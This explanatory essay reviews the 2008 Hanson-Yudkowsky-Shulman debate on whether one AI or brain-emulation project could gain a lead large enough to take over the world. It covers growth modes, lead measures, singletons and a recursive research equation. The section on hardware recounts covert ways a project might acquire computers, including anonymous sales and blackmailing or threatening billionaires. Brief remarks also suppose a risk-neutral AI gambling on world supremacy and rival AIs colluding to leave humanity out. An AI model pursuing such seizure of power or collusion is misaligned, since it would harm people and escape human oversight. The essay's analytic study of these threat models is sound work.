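# Could one leading AI or brain emulation project take over the world? The debate over how large a lead it could gain

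## The question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether one project, company or country could get so far ahead in artificial intelligence, or in software copies of human brains, that it could take over the world. The economist Robin Hanson doubted it. In a blog post of 22 November 2008, he wrote that "it is hard to see how the leader could be so far ahead" unless the world had a strong government or a powerful cartel. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post with some of its comments.

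Hanson did not explain the two exceptions, but both are ways of stopping competition. A world government could forbid rival projects or confiscate their work, leaving even a mediocre project without rivals. A cartel stops competition by agreement. If the three best projects pool what they have, the lead that matters is the pool's lead over the fourth project, which may be a good deal wider than the first project's lead over the second. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, similarly writes that world government or strong multilateral coordination could in principle stop competitive pressure, as could a strong advantage for defenders. Carl Shulman, who also wrote about brain emulation, replied under Hanson's post that a project could build a cartel out of copies of its own workers, which would make the second exception much broader than it looks.

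### Brain emulation

A brain emulation, or em, is software that copies the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Hanson's 2008 post calls ems "bots", and older writing calls them "uploads". In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how one might make them. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software would then turn the scans into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strength of each connection between them. A large enough computer could run that map, using models of how each basic part behaves.

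Emulating a brain would not require understanding how it thinks. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the job to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if he knows the language it is written in. The engineers would still need a good model of each small part of the brain, and Hanson expected those models to take longer to develop than the scanners or the computers. No one has yet emulated a human brain. Hanson guessed in 2008 that emulation was two to six decades away, and Shulman read a 2008 technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom as suggesting that it might be feasible by mid-century. However, the discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to go down to the level of molecules and that this is infeasible.

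An em that was no cleverer than the person it came from would still be a very different sort of worker, for three reasons.

The first idea is copying. A human lawyer takes a couple of decades to raise and train, while a copy of an em lawyer could start work at once. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson supposed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Bostrom thought a population of ems could double in days.

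Ems could also run faster than brains do. In his 1994 essay, Hanson calculated that, given very advanced nanotechnology, an em in a body seven millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times as fast as a person. He thought the benefit was limited, because a very fast worker whose colleagues and machinery move at human speed would spend most of the time waiting. The extra hardware might therefore not be worth its cost until whole communities of ems run fast together.

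Finally, an owner could save an em's state and restore it later, which would make the em nearly immortal and also help in managing it. Hanson worried that an em might go mad, or stop learning, after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. Its trainers could save a copy before that point and keep going back to it. They could also run the same mind through the same situation many times with small changes, which nobody can do with a human employee.

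Today's AI models fully have the first and last of these abilities. A model is a file of numbers, so its developer can run as many copies as its hardware base (the computing hardware available to it) will hold, and can restore an old version exactly by loading its file. Models have the speed-up only in part. They read and write much faster than people, but they produce their output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, so a thousand times the hardware gives something closer to a thousand copies than to one copy thinking a thousand times as fast. Models also differ from ems in a way that matters for Shulman's argument. An em begins as a known person, whose career and opinions an employer can look into, while a model's developers have to find out what it is like after training it.

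### Hanson's view of growth before 2008

In his 1994 essay on ems, Hanson already assumed a world of many competitors, with no single project in control. Investors lend ems the money to buy hardware for their copies. Competition among the copies lowers wages, and the ems willing to work for the least come to fill most jobs, perhaps as billions of copies of the first few dozen people. The result is very unequal, but total wealth rises, so a sensible tax could leave almost everyone better off.

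The essay also contains an early form of the two exceptions. Hanson argued that banning ems would only delay them, because without a world government or strong agreements between countries somebody would develop them anyway. He saw no clear military implications beyond the general risks of sudden change. To the worry that ems might seize power, he replied by asking what stops short people from killing all the tall people tonight. Many groups could take over a society if they coordinated, but they rarely do, partly because they live and work among their would-be victims and partly because they might be the next victims themselves. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted ems integrated into ordinary life and warned against treating them as property. The argument is reasonable for crowds of separate ems with separate friends and employers, but it applies much less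 to a project that picked its ems for their loyalty and kept them together.

His other main idea concerned economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted three exponential curves, for hunting, farming and industry, to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He joined the curves with a formula that let each transition be sharp or gradual. The average error was 1.7%. He then asked what would follow if the next mode were faster than industry by as much as farming and industry had each been faster than the mode before. The 2008 article repeated the exercise with rounder numbers.

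| Mode of growth | Doubling time, 1998 paper | Doubling time, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next mode (forecast) | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The two figures for industry differ because the 1998 model assumes the economy is still partway through a slow changeover to industry and has not yet reached its full industrial growth rate. In 2008 Hanson noted that output had doubled about nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, which would make another transition overdue. He thought ems were a good candidate for the cause, because they would relieve the shortage of skilled human labour, and labour accounts for most of a modern economy's output. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution,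 the economy would be doubling every year within three years of growth first visibly departing from its trend.

It would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers, because the forecast extrapolates from two or three transitions, and the 1998 paper bases the whole period before 10,000 BC on two population estimates. A commenter on the forum post *does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a formal model of his own, thought the data so bad that the mathematics might give no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate". These problems do less to undermine the weaker claim that growth has sped up enormously before and could do so again. Hanson has kept to that claim. In a later passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects output to double every few months or faster at some point in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, perhaps in the form of ems.

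### Two ways to measure a lead

Faster growth matters to the takeover question because it changes how much of an advantage a lead gives. The frontrunner is whichever project, company or country is ahead at a given time. Its *time lead* is how long the runner-up needs to reach the frontrunner's current level. Its *capability ratio* is how many times more able or productive it is than the runner-up at a given moment.

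If both projects follow the same exponential path, the ratio of their capabilities is 2^(L/D), where L is the time lead and D is the doubling time. With a one-year lead, the frontrunner is about 5% better than its rival if capability doubles every 15 years, as the world economy does. If capability doubles every month, at the slow end of Hanson's 2008 forecast, the frontrunner is about 4,000 times better. The formula applies only if the rival still needs a full year to reach the frontrunner's current level after growth speeds up, and people who agree about the growth rate can disagree about whether it would.

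### What would count as taking over

Hanson had used the phrase "take over the world" ten days earlier, about an imaginary company called UberTool that secretly improves its own tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He meant a commercial takeover, whereas Shulman had in mind control by force. In the November post, Hanson accepted that a leading nation might come to dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he evidently did not count this as taking it over.

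In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project could have this advantage without using it. The advantage is also relative to the time and place. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology good enough to conquer the world of the year 1000, which might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may need to be safe from every present and future attack, whereas a destroyer need only succeed once.

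If one project took over the world, the result might be a *singleton*. The short paper *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), which appeared in a journal in 2006, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom was using the word on a mailing list by November 1998, when he wrote that he was "still looking for a really good definition" (Bostrom 1998).

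A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a world in which everyone had come to hold the same values. States could agree to form one, with no frontrunner involved. But Bostrom also thought one could plausibly result if a single agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology, because it could then use that lead to stop others from catching up. He thought it more likely than not that some kind of singleton would eventually form. A world government strong enough to satisfy Hanson's first exception would already be close to a singleton, so Hanson is in effect claiming that, in a world without a singleton, no project is likely to become one by winning a technology race.

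### Three questions

The debate involves three separate questions about how far ahead a frontrunner can get, how large a lead it would need to take over the world, and whether it would use that advantage. People often treat these as one question, and Hanson's sentence combines the first two. It could be true because leads are always small, or because taking over the world requires an enormous one. Someone who accepts everything Hanson says about small leads can still worry if a small lead would be enough to take over.

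History helps illustrate the second and third ideas. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, one participant cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men with better technology twice brought down large empires. Others replied that disease and many local allies also helped the Spaniards. The example therefore shows that a small force can win, but it is poor evidence that its technology alone was enough.

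The same participant suggested that the United States might have dominated the world just after 1945 if it had attacked Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. It did not attack, so if it had a decisive advantage, it did not use it. Another participant doubted that the advantage was decisive, since the Soviet Union had recently lost a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany and recovered. A third added that a government facing even odds of global supremacy or destruction would probably decline the bet, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk might take it. Grace observed that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found it much harder to gain control in the same way. The American case therefore leaves it uncertain how large a lead is enough, but it suggests that a country can hold a large military lead for years without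 trying to conquer everyone.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson's post was part of a long exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They mainly debated "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would far surpass everything else. They agreed on much, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its risks already deserved attention. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

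Hanson focused on brain emulations (ems) because he thought they would probably arrive before hand-coded AI and because he understood that scenario best. He wanted to know whether anyone in a world of ems would need to worry about the goals of a single winner. Shulman replied in the comments and then in a guest post. After many objections, Hanson pointed out that his scenario assumed ems were the only form of machine intelligence, and that other cases would need separate arguments.

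## 2008: Hanson's argument that leads stay small

Hanson made his case in the post "Emulations Go Foom", chapter 15 of his debate book with Yudkowsky. Most of it is a story about investors, from before anyone has built an em (a brain emulation) to the point where ems are cheap enough to sell.

### From the first em to the first sale

An em that costs more to run than any human earns is of little direct use, but exclusive rights to make one that costs less to run than most people earn would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson thought a prize that large might justify society spending a trillion dollars on a project with a 1% chance of success. He doubted that anyone could persuade investors to fund it, because too many clever-looking people make wild claims. But once a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade, and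 the others would learn from their failures.

The first working em might be of little practical use. In a guest post, the economist James Miller imagined an em that thought at a tenth of human speed. A group with $300 million could run it by renting roughly $3 billion worth of computers for the thousand hours needed to prove its claim. The group would become famous, and everyone else would learn years in advance that cheap ems were coming.

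Hanson thought the first project's lead over the next would depend on how many different ways there are to emulate a brain. If there were many, each rival might have to rebuild its project before it could copy the winner. But he could not imagine there being that many, and he expected news of even a very expensive success to attract enormous investment. He therefore found it hard to see how the leader could be "much more than a year ahead".

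This estimate is a judgement with no calculation behind it. It also depends more than it may seem on rivals copying the first success. If fifty groups each have an independent 1% chance, most likely none will succeed, and a group that does succeed will probably be the only one. Rivals catch up within a year only if they find out what worked and can get the staff and equipment to repeat it.

The leader's main task would then be to make its em cheaper. Hanson expected that engineers could at first easily cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, by simplifying the emulation and checking that the em stayed sane. Further savings would soon become hard to find. A few insights would matter a lot, but most of the gains would come from many small improvements.

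Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small team could have pulled far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, it was this one. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was unfair because a mouse does very little to improve its user's brain.

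The early savings are a problem for Hanson's argument, however. Suppose the leader cuts the computing power needed to run each em a thousandfold in its first year, and the runner-up is exactly a year behind. On the same hardware, the leader can then run a thousand ems for each one its rival runs. The gap would narrow as the leader ran out of further savings, but for a while a one-year lead would be a very large advantage.

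Some project would begin selling ems once they cost well below the wages of a profession whose members were available to scan. Selling them would risk more leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. The money might help the seller pull ahead, but slowly, because regulators might take months or years to approve ems, and customers would need time to accept them and reorganise their work. Meanwhile, competition would be fierce. The first project to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell ems, and the first to sell them might not be the first to make them really cheap, which would bring in more revenue. Success at that stage would depend on thousands of production details and on relations with suppliers, distributors and regulators.

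Shulman thought the leader might not sell its ems. Profits are a weak motive for a chief executive who expects ems to upset the economic system in which the company would use those profits. The delays Hanson described also apply mainly to outside customers. Shulman's main argument starts from the point that a project can put its ems to work on its own research without waiting for the market to accept them.

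A week after his original post, Hanson conceded that a single group could quickly gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells when computers already cost far less than human wages. That group would have cheap ems at once. If cheap computers instead arrive after the scanners and cell models, ems will start out expensive and displace human workers gradually. Hanson's own 1994 essay had predicted that the cell models would take longest, which makes the sudden arrival of cheap ems a plausible case. He also acknowledged in 2014 that an em that almost works is not very useful, so small steps in research could produce a sudden jump in what a project can do.

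### Britain, farmers and chimpanzees

Hanson's upper limit on a project's lead was the dominance Britain once had as the origin of the Industrial Revolution. That limit would not reassure everyone, because the British Empire at its height governed about a quarter of the world's people, many of whom could reasonably have felt that Britain had taken over their part of the world. But Britain could not stop the United States and Germany from industrializing, and both had overtaken it in manufacturing by 1914.

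Hanson expected the limit to hold because of what had happened in earlier transitions. In his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, he added the arrival of animal brains, about 600 million years ago, to his earlier list of hunting, farming and industry. He preferred such comparisons to detailed stories about the future, because people forget how quickly errors accumulate in those stories.

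His post *History of Transition Inequality*, from the same month, compares how much the first movers gained in earlier transitions. At times in human prehistory, a few thousand people at most were the ancestors of everyone now alive, and later waves of migrants from Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. The spread of farming was less one-sided. Invading farmers seem to have supplied only 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, because the locals learned to farm quickly enough to survive. Western Europe, where industry began, had about 18% of the world's population in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of the people alive today descend from those Europeans. He concluded that their share had grown by less than a factor of 2.5, although his own figures give a limit nearer 2.8.

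The trend supports Hanson's argument, but descendants are a poor measure of power. Hanson noted that Western Europe gained more in GDP, and a count of descendants hardly reflects its colonial empires. Local people also had generations to learn farming from their new neighbours, whereas a rival em project might have only months. For the trend to continue, knowledge would have to spread faster as growth sped up.

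Hanson attributed the shrinking gains to innovations leaking more easily to others. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so when early humans acquired some crucial improvement to their brains, chimpanzees had no way to get it, and it could spread only as humans spread. Farmers and industrialists, by contrast, had neighbours who could watch them, talk to them and copy them.

Leaks were one of fifteen factors Hanson had listed six days before "Emulations Go Foom". Leads tend to grow when competitors have very unequal resources, when past success makes further success easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They tend to shrink when firms need inputs from each other or share technical standards. Adding competitors brings the second-best closer to the best but leaves the average competitor further behind the best. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list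 and added to it. The two additions he thought mattered most for AI were differences in how the competitors are built and how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further.

### Whether rivals could copy a better mind

Yudkowsky thought machine intelligence would create something like a new species boundary. In a chapter called "Surprised by Brains", he imagined two observers arguing about early humans. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee isn't worth the effort, given what it can offer in return. Yudkowsky expected AIs to advance mainly by rewriting their own minds. People can buy a computer mouse and plug it in, but they can't do that with an improved piece of brain. He thought rival AIs might also struggle to adopt each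 other's improvements, because AI projects had so little design in common.

Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the others. I think the answer depends on how similar the AIs are.

All ems copy the human brain, so a change that helps one project's ems would probably help another's. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore weak against Hanson's scenario, though stronger against a world of AIs built on different principles. It is serious for biological humans in either case. Yudkowsky warned that even if rival AIs kept pace with one another, they might reach a compromise that left humanity out.

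### Keeping secrets

Shulman doubted that projects leak as much as Hanson supposed. He wrote that companies quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, citing Google and the investment firm Renaissance. Armed forces, he added, have kept many secrets for much longer when the people involved supported the organisation's aims. He said the Manhattan Project struggled to keep its atomic bomb secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but counterintelligence against Nazi Germany was more successful.

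Hanson replied that he had never denied that people can keep secrets. He had said only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely right, but it is a weak claim, since a project could leak much more than humans did to chimpanzees and still keep its rivals two years behind.

The Soviet case also shows that leaked knowledge may not be enough. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans, partly because it had to find uranium and build the plants to process it. A finished em would be easier to steal because it is a file, and a thief with suitable computers could run it. The leader would therefore have to protect its ems as well as the knowledge of how to make them. If Shulman is right that secrecy depends on loyalty, a project that chose its ems for their loyalty might prevent leaks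 better than the Manhattan Project did.

### A project that needs no trade

Hanson's argument assumes that the leader needs other people. A project that hides its work has nothing to sell, and without revenue it will struggle to buy what it needs. In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky considered a project that could make everything for itself. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, by contrast, had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and could improve neither. A project can improve more of its inputs if it makes more of them itself.

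Yudkowsky's example was advanced nanotechnology, meaning tiny factories that build things from individual atoms. These factories could use the materials around them to make solar cells for power and more factories. He imagined a hundred groups racing to build them, with one group a week ahead. By one calculation, some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days, so a one-week lead sounds decisive.

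He then gave reasons to doubt it. A group with self-copying factories would still have to design weapons, or some other means of governing. Self-copying would also develop gradually. By the time one country had factories that could make all their own parts, other countries would have factories that could make most of theirs, and would still have their nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive without giving anyone a sudden advantage.

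Ems would make the race less stable. Suppose powerful nanocomputers already exist, and one team has ems doing research a day before anyone else. At 10,000 times human speed, the ems get about a year of working time in an hour. They might use it to reach 100,000 times human speed, which would give them over ten years in the next hour. Hanson asked whether this relied on the team's factories multiplying within the day. Yudkowsky answered that what mattered was the computers already available, and that about a cubic metre of them might be enough.

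He did not expect this, because he thought someone would use such computers to build a dangerous AI first. He also accepted that the advantage would disappear if ems came while computers were still slow, since an em running at a hundredth of human speed would give its owner no special lead. This is very close to Hanson's exception about late breakthroughs. Both men, in effect, thought it mattered a great deal whether fast, cheap computers were already available when the first good em arrived.

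Hanson's answer, "Dreams of Autarky", excerpted an essay he had written in 1999. Autarky means self-sufficiency, and he thought futurists expected far too much of it. They imagined space colonies that supply all their own needs, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build one. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they remain far ahead. One group could outgrow the world only if progress in its field depended solely on advances that the group could keep producing by itself.

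Yudkowsky replied that removing people from a process helps most when the last person is removed, because only then can the whole process run at machine speed. Hanson agreed that automation would increase, but pointed out that automated factories can trade too. Each group might automate the part it does best and ship the results to the others. Yudkowsky observed that computers do most of their own processing, even though sending data to distant specialised machines costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing, and it is a poor description of AI today. Much of today's AI runs on specialised chips in distant data centres, and the companies that train the leading models depend on a long international supply chain for those chips.

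Hanson has so far had the stronger argument in this exchange on hardware. But a project does not have to make its own chips to pull ahead. It may only need to acquire enough of them before its suppliers and rivals understand what it is doing.

### How lumpy is innovation?

Yudkowsky later described the disagreement in terms of how steep a landscape is. If the ground is smooth enough, no project pulls far ahead, even when projects keep their discoveries to themselves. On steeper ground, one project can dominate unless projects share their discoveries. If there are cliffs, a single discovery could give one project the option of taking over the world even after years of sharing. He thought sharing could probably prevent a winner in nanotechnology, but he expected cliffs in AI. Hanson wanted "a damn good additional argument" from anyone who thought AI so different from every earlier technology.

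In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson restated his position with software in mind. He argued that a small project that takes over the world must at some point innovate faster than everyone else combined. Software that helps people write better software would not be enough, because it helps the rest of the world as well. Hanson also saw no single place where a project could improve intelligence, since he used the word to mean being good at many mental tasks, which takes many good specialised parts. He compared the idea of one project making such a leap to how someone in the year 1000, told that industry was coming and involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

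A large lead would therefore require *lumpy* innovation, in which much of the progress comes from a few big advances. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, Hanson wrote that believers in a sudden takeover expect a team to discover a very powerful set of changes to AI system design. The team would also have to outgrow a world economy in which others were innovating, stealing and guarding against theft. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) recalled a similar, older forecast by Marx and Engels, who expected a monopolist to dominate each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms.

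Hanson argues that lumps of this size are rare. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he mentioned records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. He also said that the most-cited academic papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the pattern is much the same in every field.

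The citation evidence is weaker than it looks. If every field shows the same pattern, that could mean every field is equally lumpy, or that citations measure lumpiness poorly. Citations also miss the most relevant work here, which companies and armed forces keep secret. And small advances can add up to a sudden result, as with the atomic bomb, where no improvement added explosive power until the whole device worked. Hanson counts nuclear weapons among the rare exceptions, and his remark about ems that almost work suggests that emulation could be another.

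AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a better measure of a lump, the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. The group considers large jumps extremely rare across technologies and has found no convincing reason to expect one in AI, though it regards the question as open. A jump worth five years of progress would put its discoverer up to five years further ahead at the old pace, but only until others copied it.

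The clearest evidence against Hanson would be a project that made such a jump and kept it to itself for well over a year. Other evidence against him would be leading projects growing faster because they stopped selling their best systems, or methods that worked for one project regularly failing for others. Near ties between the leading projects support him. In *Foom Update*, he wrote that the best recent AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, and sensibly called this weak evidence.

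Hanson told AI Impacts that he might also change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates. He read the existing research as showing that several modest changes had given humans language and culture. He considered AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, a lump, but no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He has argued that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should change an estimate only slightly, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky complained that if Hanson was wrong, the world might end before he found out.

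In the same 2019 interview, Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too slow. But fast progress alone would not refute his argument that leads stay small, because it can still consist of small steps that rivals match within months.

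## 2008: Shulman's argument from copied workers and bought hardware

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, answered Hanson on the day Hanson's post appeared. He accepted Hanson's story up to the point where a brain emulation (em) becomes cheaper than a skilled worker. But he thought that if the frontrunner set its ems to work on designing better ems, it would soon have more and better researchers than all the world's AI and neuroscience departments.

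### Copying the engineers

A billion-dollar em project might employ thousands of researchers of very uneven quality. Hiring more is slow because newcomers have to learn several fields and then the project's own design. Once an em costs less to run than a good engineer earns, the project can copy its best engineers instead, and the copies already know the design.

If the ems need to learn something new, one of them can study it at high speed, and the project can then copy that em. For a subject that takes a person five years to master, a million human engineers would need five million years of study between them. One em running a hundred times faster than a person would master it in 18 days, and a million copies of that em would need no further study. The number of experts the project could run would then depend on how many computers it had.

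Shulman pointed out that a few thousand people, many of them less able than the best, would still have been making good progress just before this point. He therefore expected millions of copies of the best to make much faster progress, even if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

Shulman was too quick to assume that a large share of one country's server farms could run millions of ems. He inferred this from the claim that an em would cost less than a highly paid human. But if a good engineer costs $100,000 a year and an em costs only slightly less, the hardware for a million ems would rent for nearly $100 billion a year, about twice what the world spent on new servers in 2008. Either the world would need many more computers by the time ems arrive, or ems would have to be much cheaper than engineers.

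In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman asked whether a million ems, each running a thousand times faster than a person, could fail to build a superhuman AI from scratch within a month. The question is fair, since they would put in about 83 million years of work. But they would need roughly as much hardware as a billion ems running at human speed. At the same price, this would cost $100 trillion a year, more than the whole world economy produced in 2008. The project could afford such a workforce only after making its ems about a thousand times cheaper. Shulman could reasonably assume savings of that size, because Hanson expected them.

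### The equation

Shulman described the research with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and ems have so far spent on improving em design. The project's hardware base is *h*. The efficiency level, *e*, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge accumulates. The number of ems at work is then *h* times *e*. Each adds one researcher-year per year, so

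ds/dt = h·e(s)

He treated *h* as fixed in the short run, so all the growth comes from better software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* has the same structure, with AI systems in place of ems.

Shulman did not specify how efficiency depends on knowledge, and a reader of the original post asked for an explanation "using equations". A simple choice is e = k·s^r, where *e* is efficiency, *s* is cumulative software research and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* is the returns to software research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. To double its efficiency, the project has to quadruple its cumulative research if *r* is 0.5, but only double it if *r* is 1.

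For example, if the knowledge at the start counts as one unit and hk = 1 per year, the ems, working at their initial efficiency, would need a year to do as much research as people had done in the whole history of the project. If 5,000 people had worked for ten years, matching their work in one year would take 50,000 ems. The table also shows the results for ten times the hardware.

| Returns to research (r) | Knowledge after t years, if hk = 1 | Result if hk = 1 | Result with ten times the hardware |
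|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | reaches 4 after 2 years | reaches 4 after 10 weeks |
| 1 | 2.718^t | doubles every 0.69 years | doubles every 25 days |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | becomes infinite at 2 years | becomes infinite at 10 weeks |

With *r* at 0.5, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With *r* at 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. With *r* at 1.5, each doubling is quicker than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into two years. No real project could reach infinity, because a working mind needs some minimum amount of computation. The result means only that growth would keep accelerating until *r* fell or another limit took over.

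### What more hardware does

Shulman wrote that steady doubling would require a different function e(s) for each amount of hardware, *h*. Self-improvement would become very slow with much less hardware, while ten times more would produce "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

This is wrong, at least as a statement about his own equation. If efficiency is proportional to knowledge, knowledge doubles at a steady rate for every value of *h*, and the hardware determines only how long a doubling takes. For any other e(s), hardware likewise changes only how soon knowledge reaches a given level. Rearranging the equation gives ds/e(s) = h·dt, so the knowledge gained depends only on the amount of hardware multiplied by its running time. More hardware would therefore bring any slowdown in growth sooner, but wouldn't prevent it. A project with ten times the hardware gets in about five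 weeks what it would otherwise get in a year.

Shulman's remark about diminishing returns has the same problem. He thought that on a small hardware base each software improvement would add little research power, which diminishing returns might cancel out, whereas a large base would produce an explosion. But a 10% gain in efficiency adds 10% to the ems' research power whether the project has a hundred machines or a million. The value of *r* determines whether that is enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement. The debate over how far AI software could improve itself has since been largely about estimates of *r*.

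Part of Shulman's claim still holds once we count the human staff, whom the equation leaves out. If a project has little hardware, its progress can stay close to the old human pace for a while. For example, a project with 5,000 human researchers and enough hardware for 500 ems would work 10% faster than before. With enough hardware for 50,000 ems, it would immediately work eleven times as fast.

Pace also matters more in a race than whether growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, which Shulman's argument did not require. Suppose *r* is only 0.5, but the project has enough hardware for five million ems, a hundred times as many as in the first example. After a year its ems are 51 times as efficient as at the start, even though growth has been slowing down all year. A rival a year behind would be in serious trouble, although the frontrunner's growth would eventually become slow.

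A more serious doubt is whether researcher-years simply add up. Two years later, Shulman gave a talk with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, and Sandberg (2010) summarised it in *Why early singularities are softer*. They argued that some research has to happen in order, because some experiments can't be designed until the results of earlier ones are known. Ten thousand people working for one year therefore probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten, although Shulman's 2008 equation counts them as equal.

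One way to allow for this is to raise the workforce to a power below 1. If research output grows only with the square root of the number of ems, ten times the hardware makes research about three times faster. Even *r* = 1.5 then no longer gives runaway growth.

A project can partly solve this problem by using its hardware to run ems faster. A thousand ems running ten times faster than people can do ten years of work, in the proper order, in one year. The speed-up applies to reading, arguing, programming and most tests of a new em, since those tests run on computers. It does not help with scanning another brain or waiting for living tissue to react. The tests also use hardware that could otherwise run researchers, and the equation does not account for this.

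### Where the hardware would come from

A government could give its project a large share of the country's server farms. Shulman thought that governments would seize any private project they noticed, and that it was absurd to expect otherwise. He still described how a company might get the hardware if governments left it alone.

The project could use fast ems to produce music, games, books and other art of very high quality. It could sell these online through a company it had bought, without mentioning who made them. Later, as costs fell, the ems could also staff telephone sex lines. The ems would never leave the project's computers, so customers could not steal them. The profits would pay for more research, which would make the ems cheaper still.

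This would probably work at first, and it avoids the delays that Hanson expected before customers accepted ems. But it would be hard to expand without attracting attention. The $100 billion a year needed for a million ems is several times what record companies earned worldwide in 2008. An unknown seller would have to take over much of the world's entertainment business, and journalists and tax inspectors would then ask who was writing the songs.

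Shulman's other suggestion was to approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms. The project could contact them anonymously and demonstrate its speed to prove it had succeeded, for instance by writing a long, complex text on any subject immediately after a request. (Any chatbot can now do this, so the demonstration would no longer prove much.) The project could then promise them "the Moon", or use persuasion, blackmail or threats.

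Every approach risks exposure because it tells somebody that an unknown group has working ems. If the project contacts 30 people and each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, there is a 79% chance that at least one does. A blackmailed billionaire might be more or less likely to talk than that, but a plan that relies on dozens of powerful strangers keeping quiet is not very good.

The two private routes also conflict. Selling songs is safe because the ems stay on the project's own computers, but running ems in somebody else's server farm puts them on machines whose owner may be able to inspect or copy them. Encryption could reduce this danger, but the risk would still be large for a project that depends on being the only one with the design. The project could instead build its own data centre, but that is slow and hard to hide.

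All these routes assume that enough computers already exist. In their 2010 talk, Sandberg and Shulman said this depends on what had delayed the first human-level AI. If the delay was due to expensive hardware, the first AI would use nearly all the hardware its makers could afford, leaving little for copies, and growth would have to wait for new machines. If the delay was due to software, hardware would have kept improving in the meantime, creating a *hardware overhang*, meaning more than enough computers to run many copies as soon as the software worked. Sandberg noted that the same reasoning applies to ems if neuroscience is what delays them, which is the late breakthrough that Hanson had allowed for. Shulman's 2008 argument is much stronger if there is such an overhang.

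### What one large buyer does to the price

In a comment on Hanson's original post, Shulman had written that the ems would "buy up much of the existing hardware base", in several countries. He did not discuss how this would affect the price of hardware.

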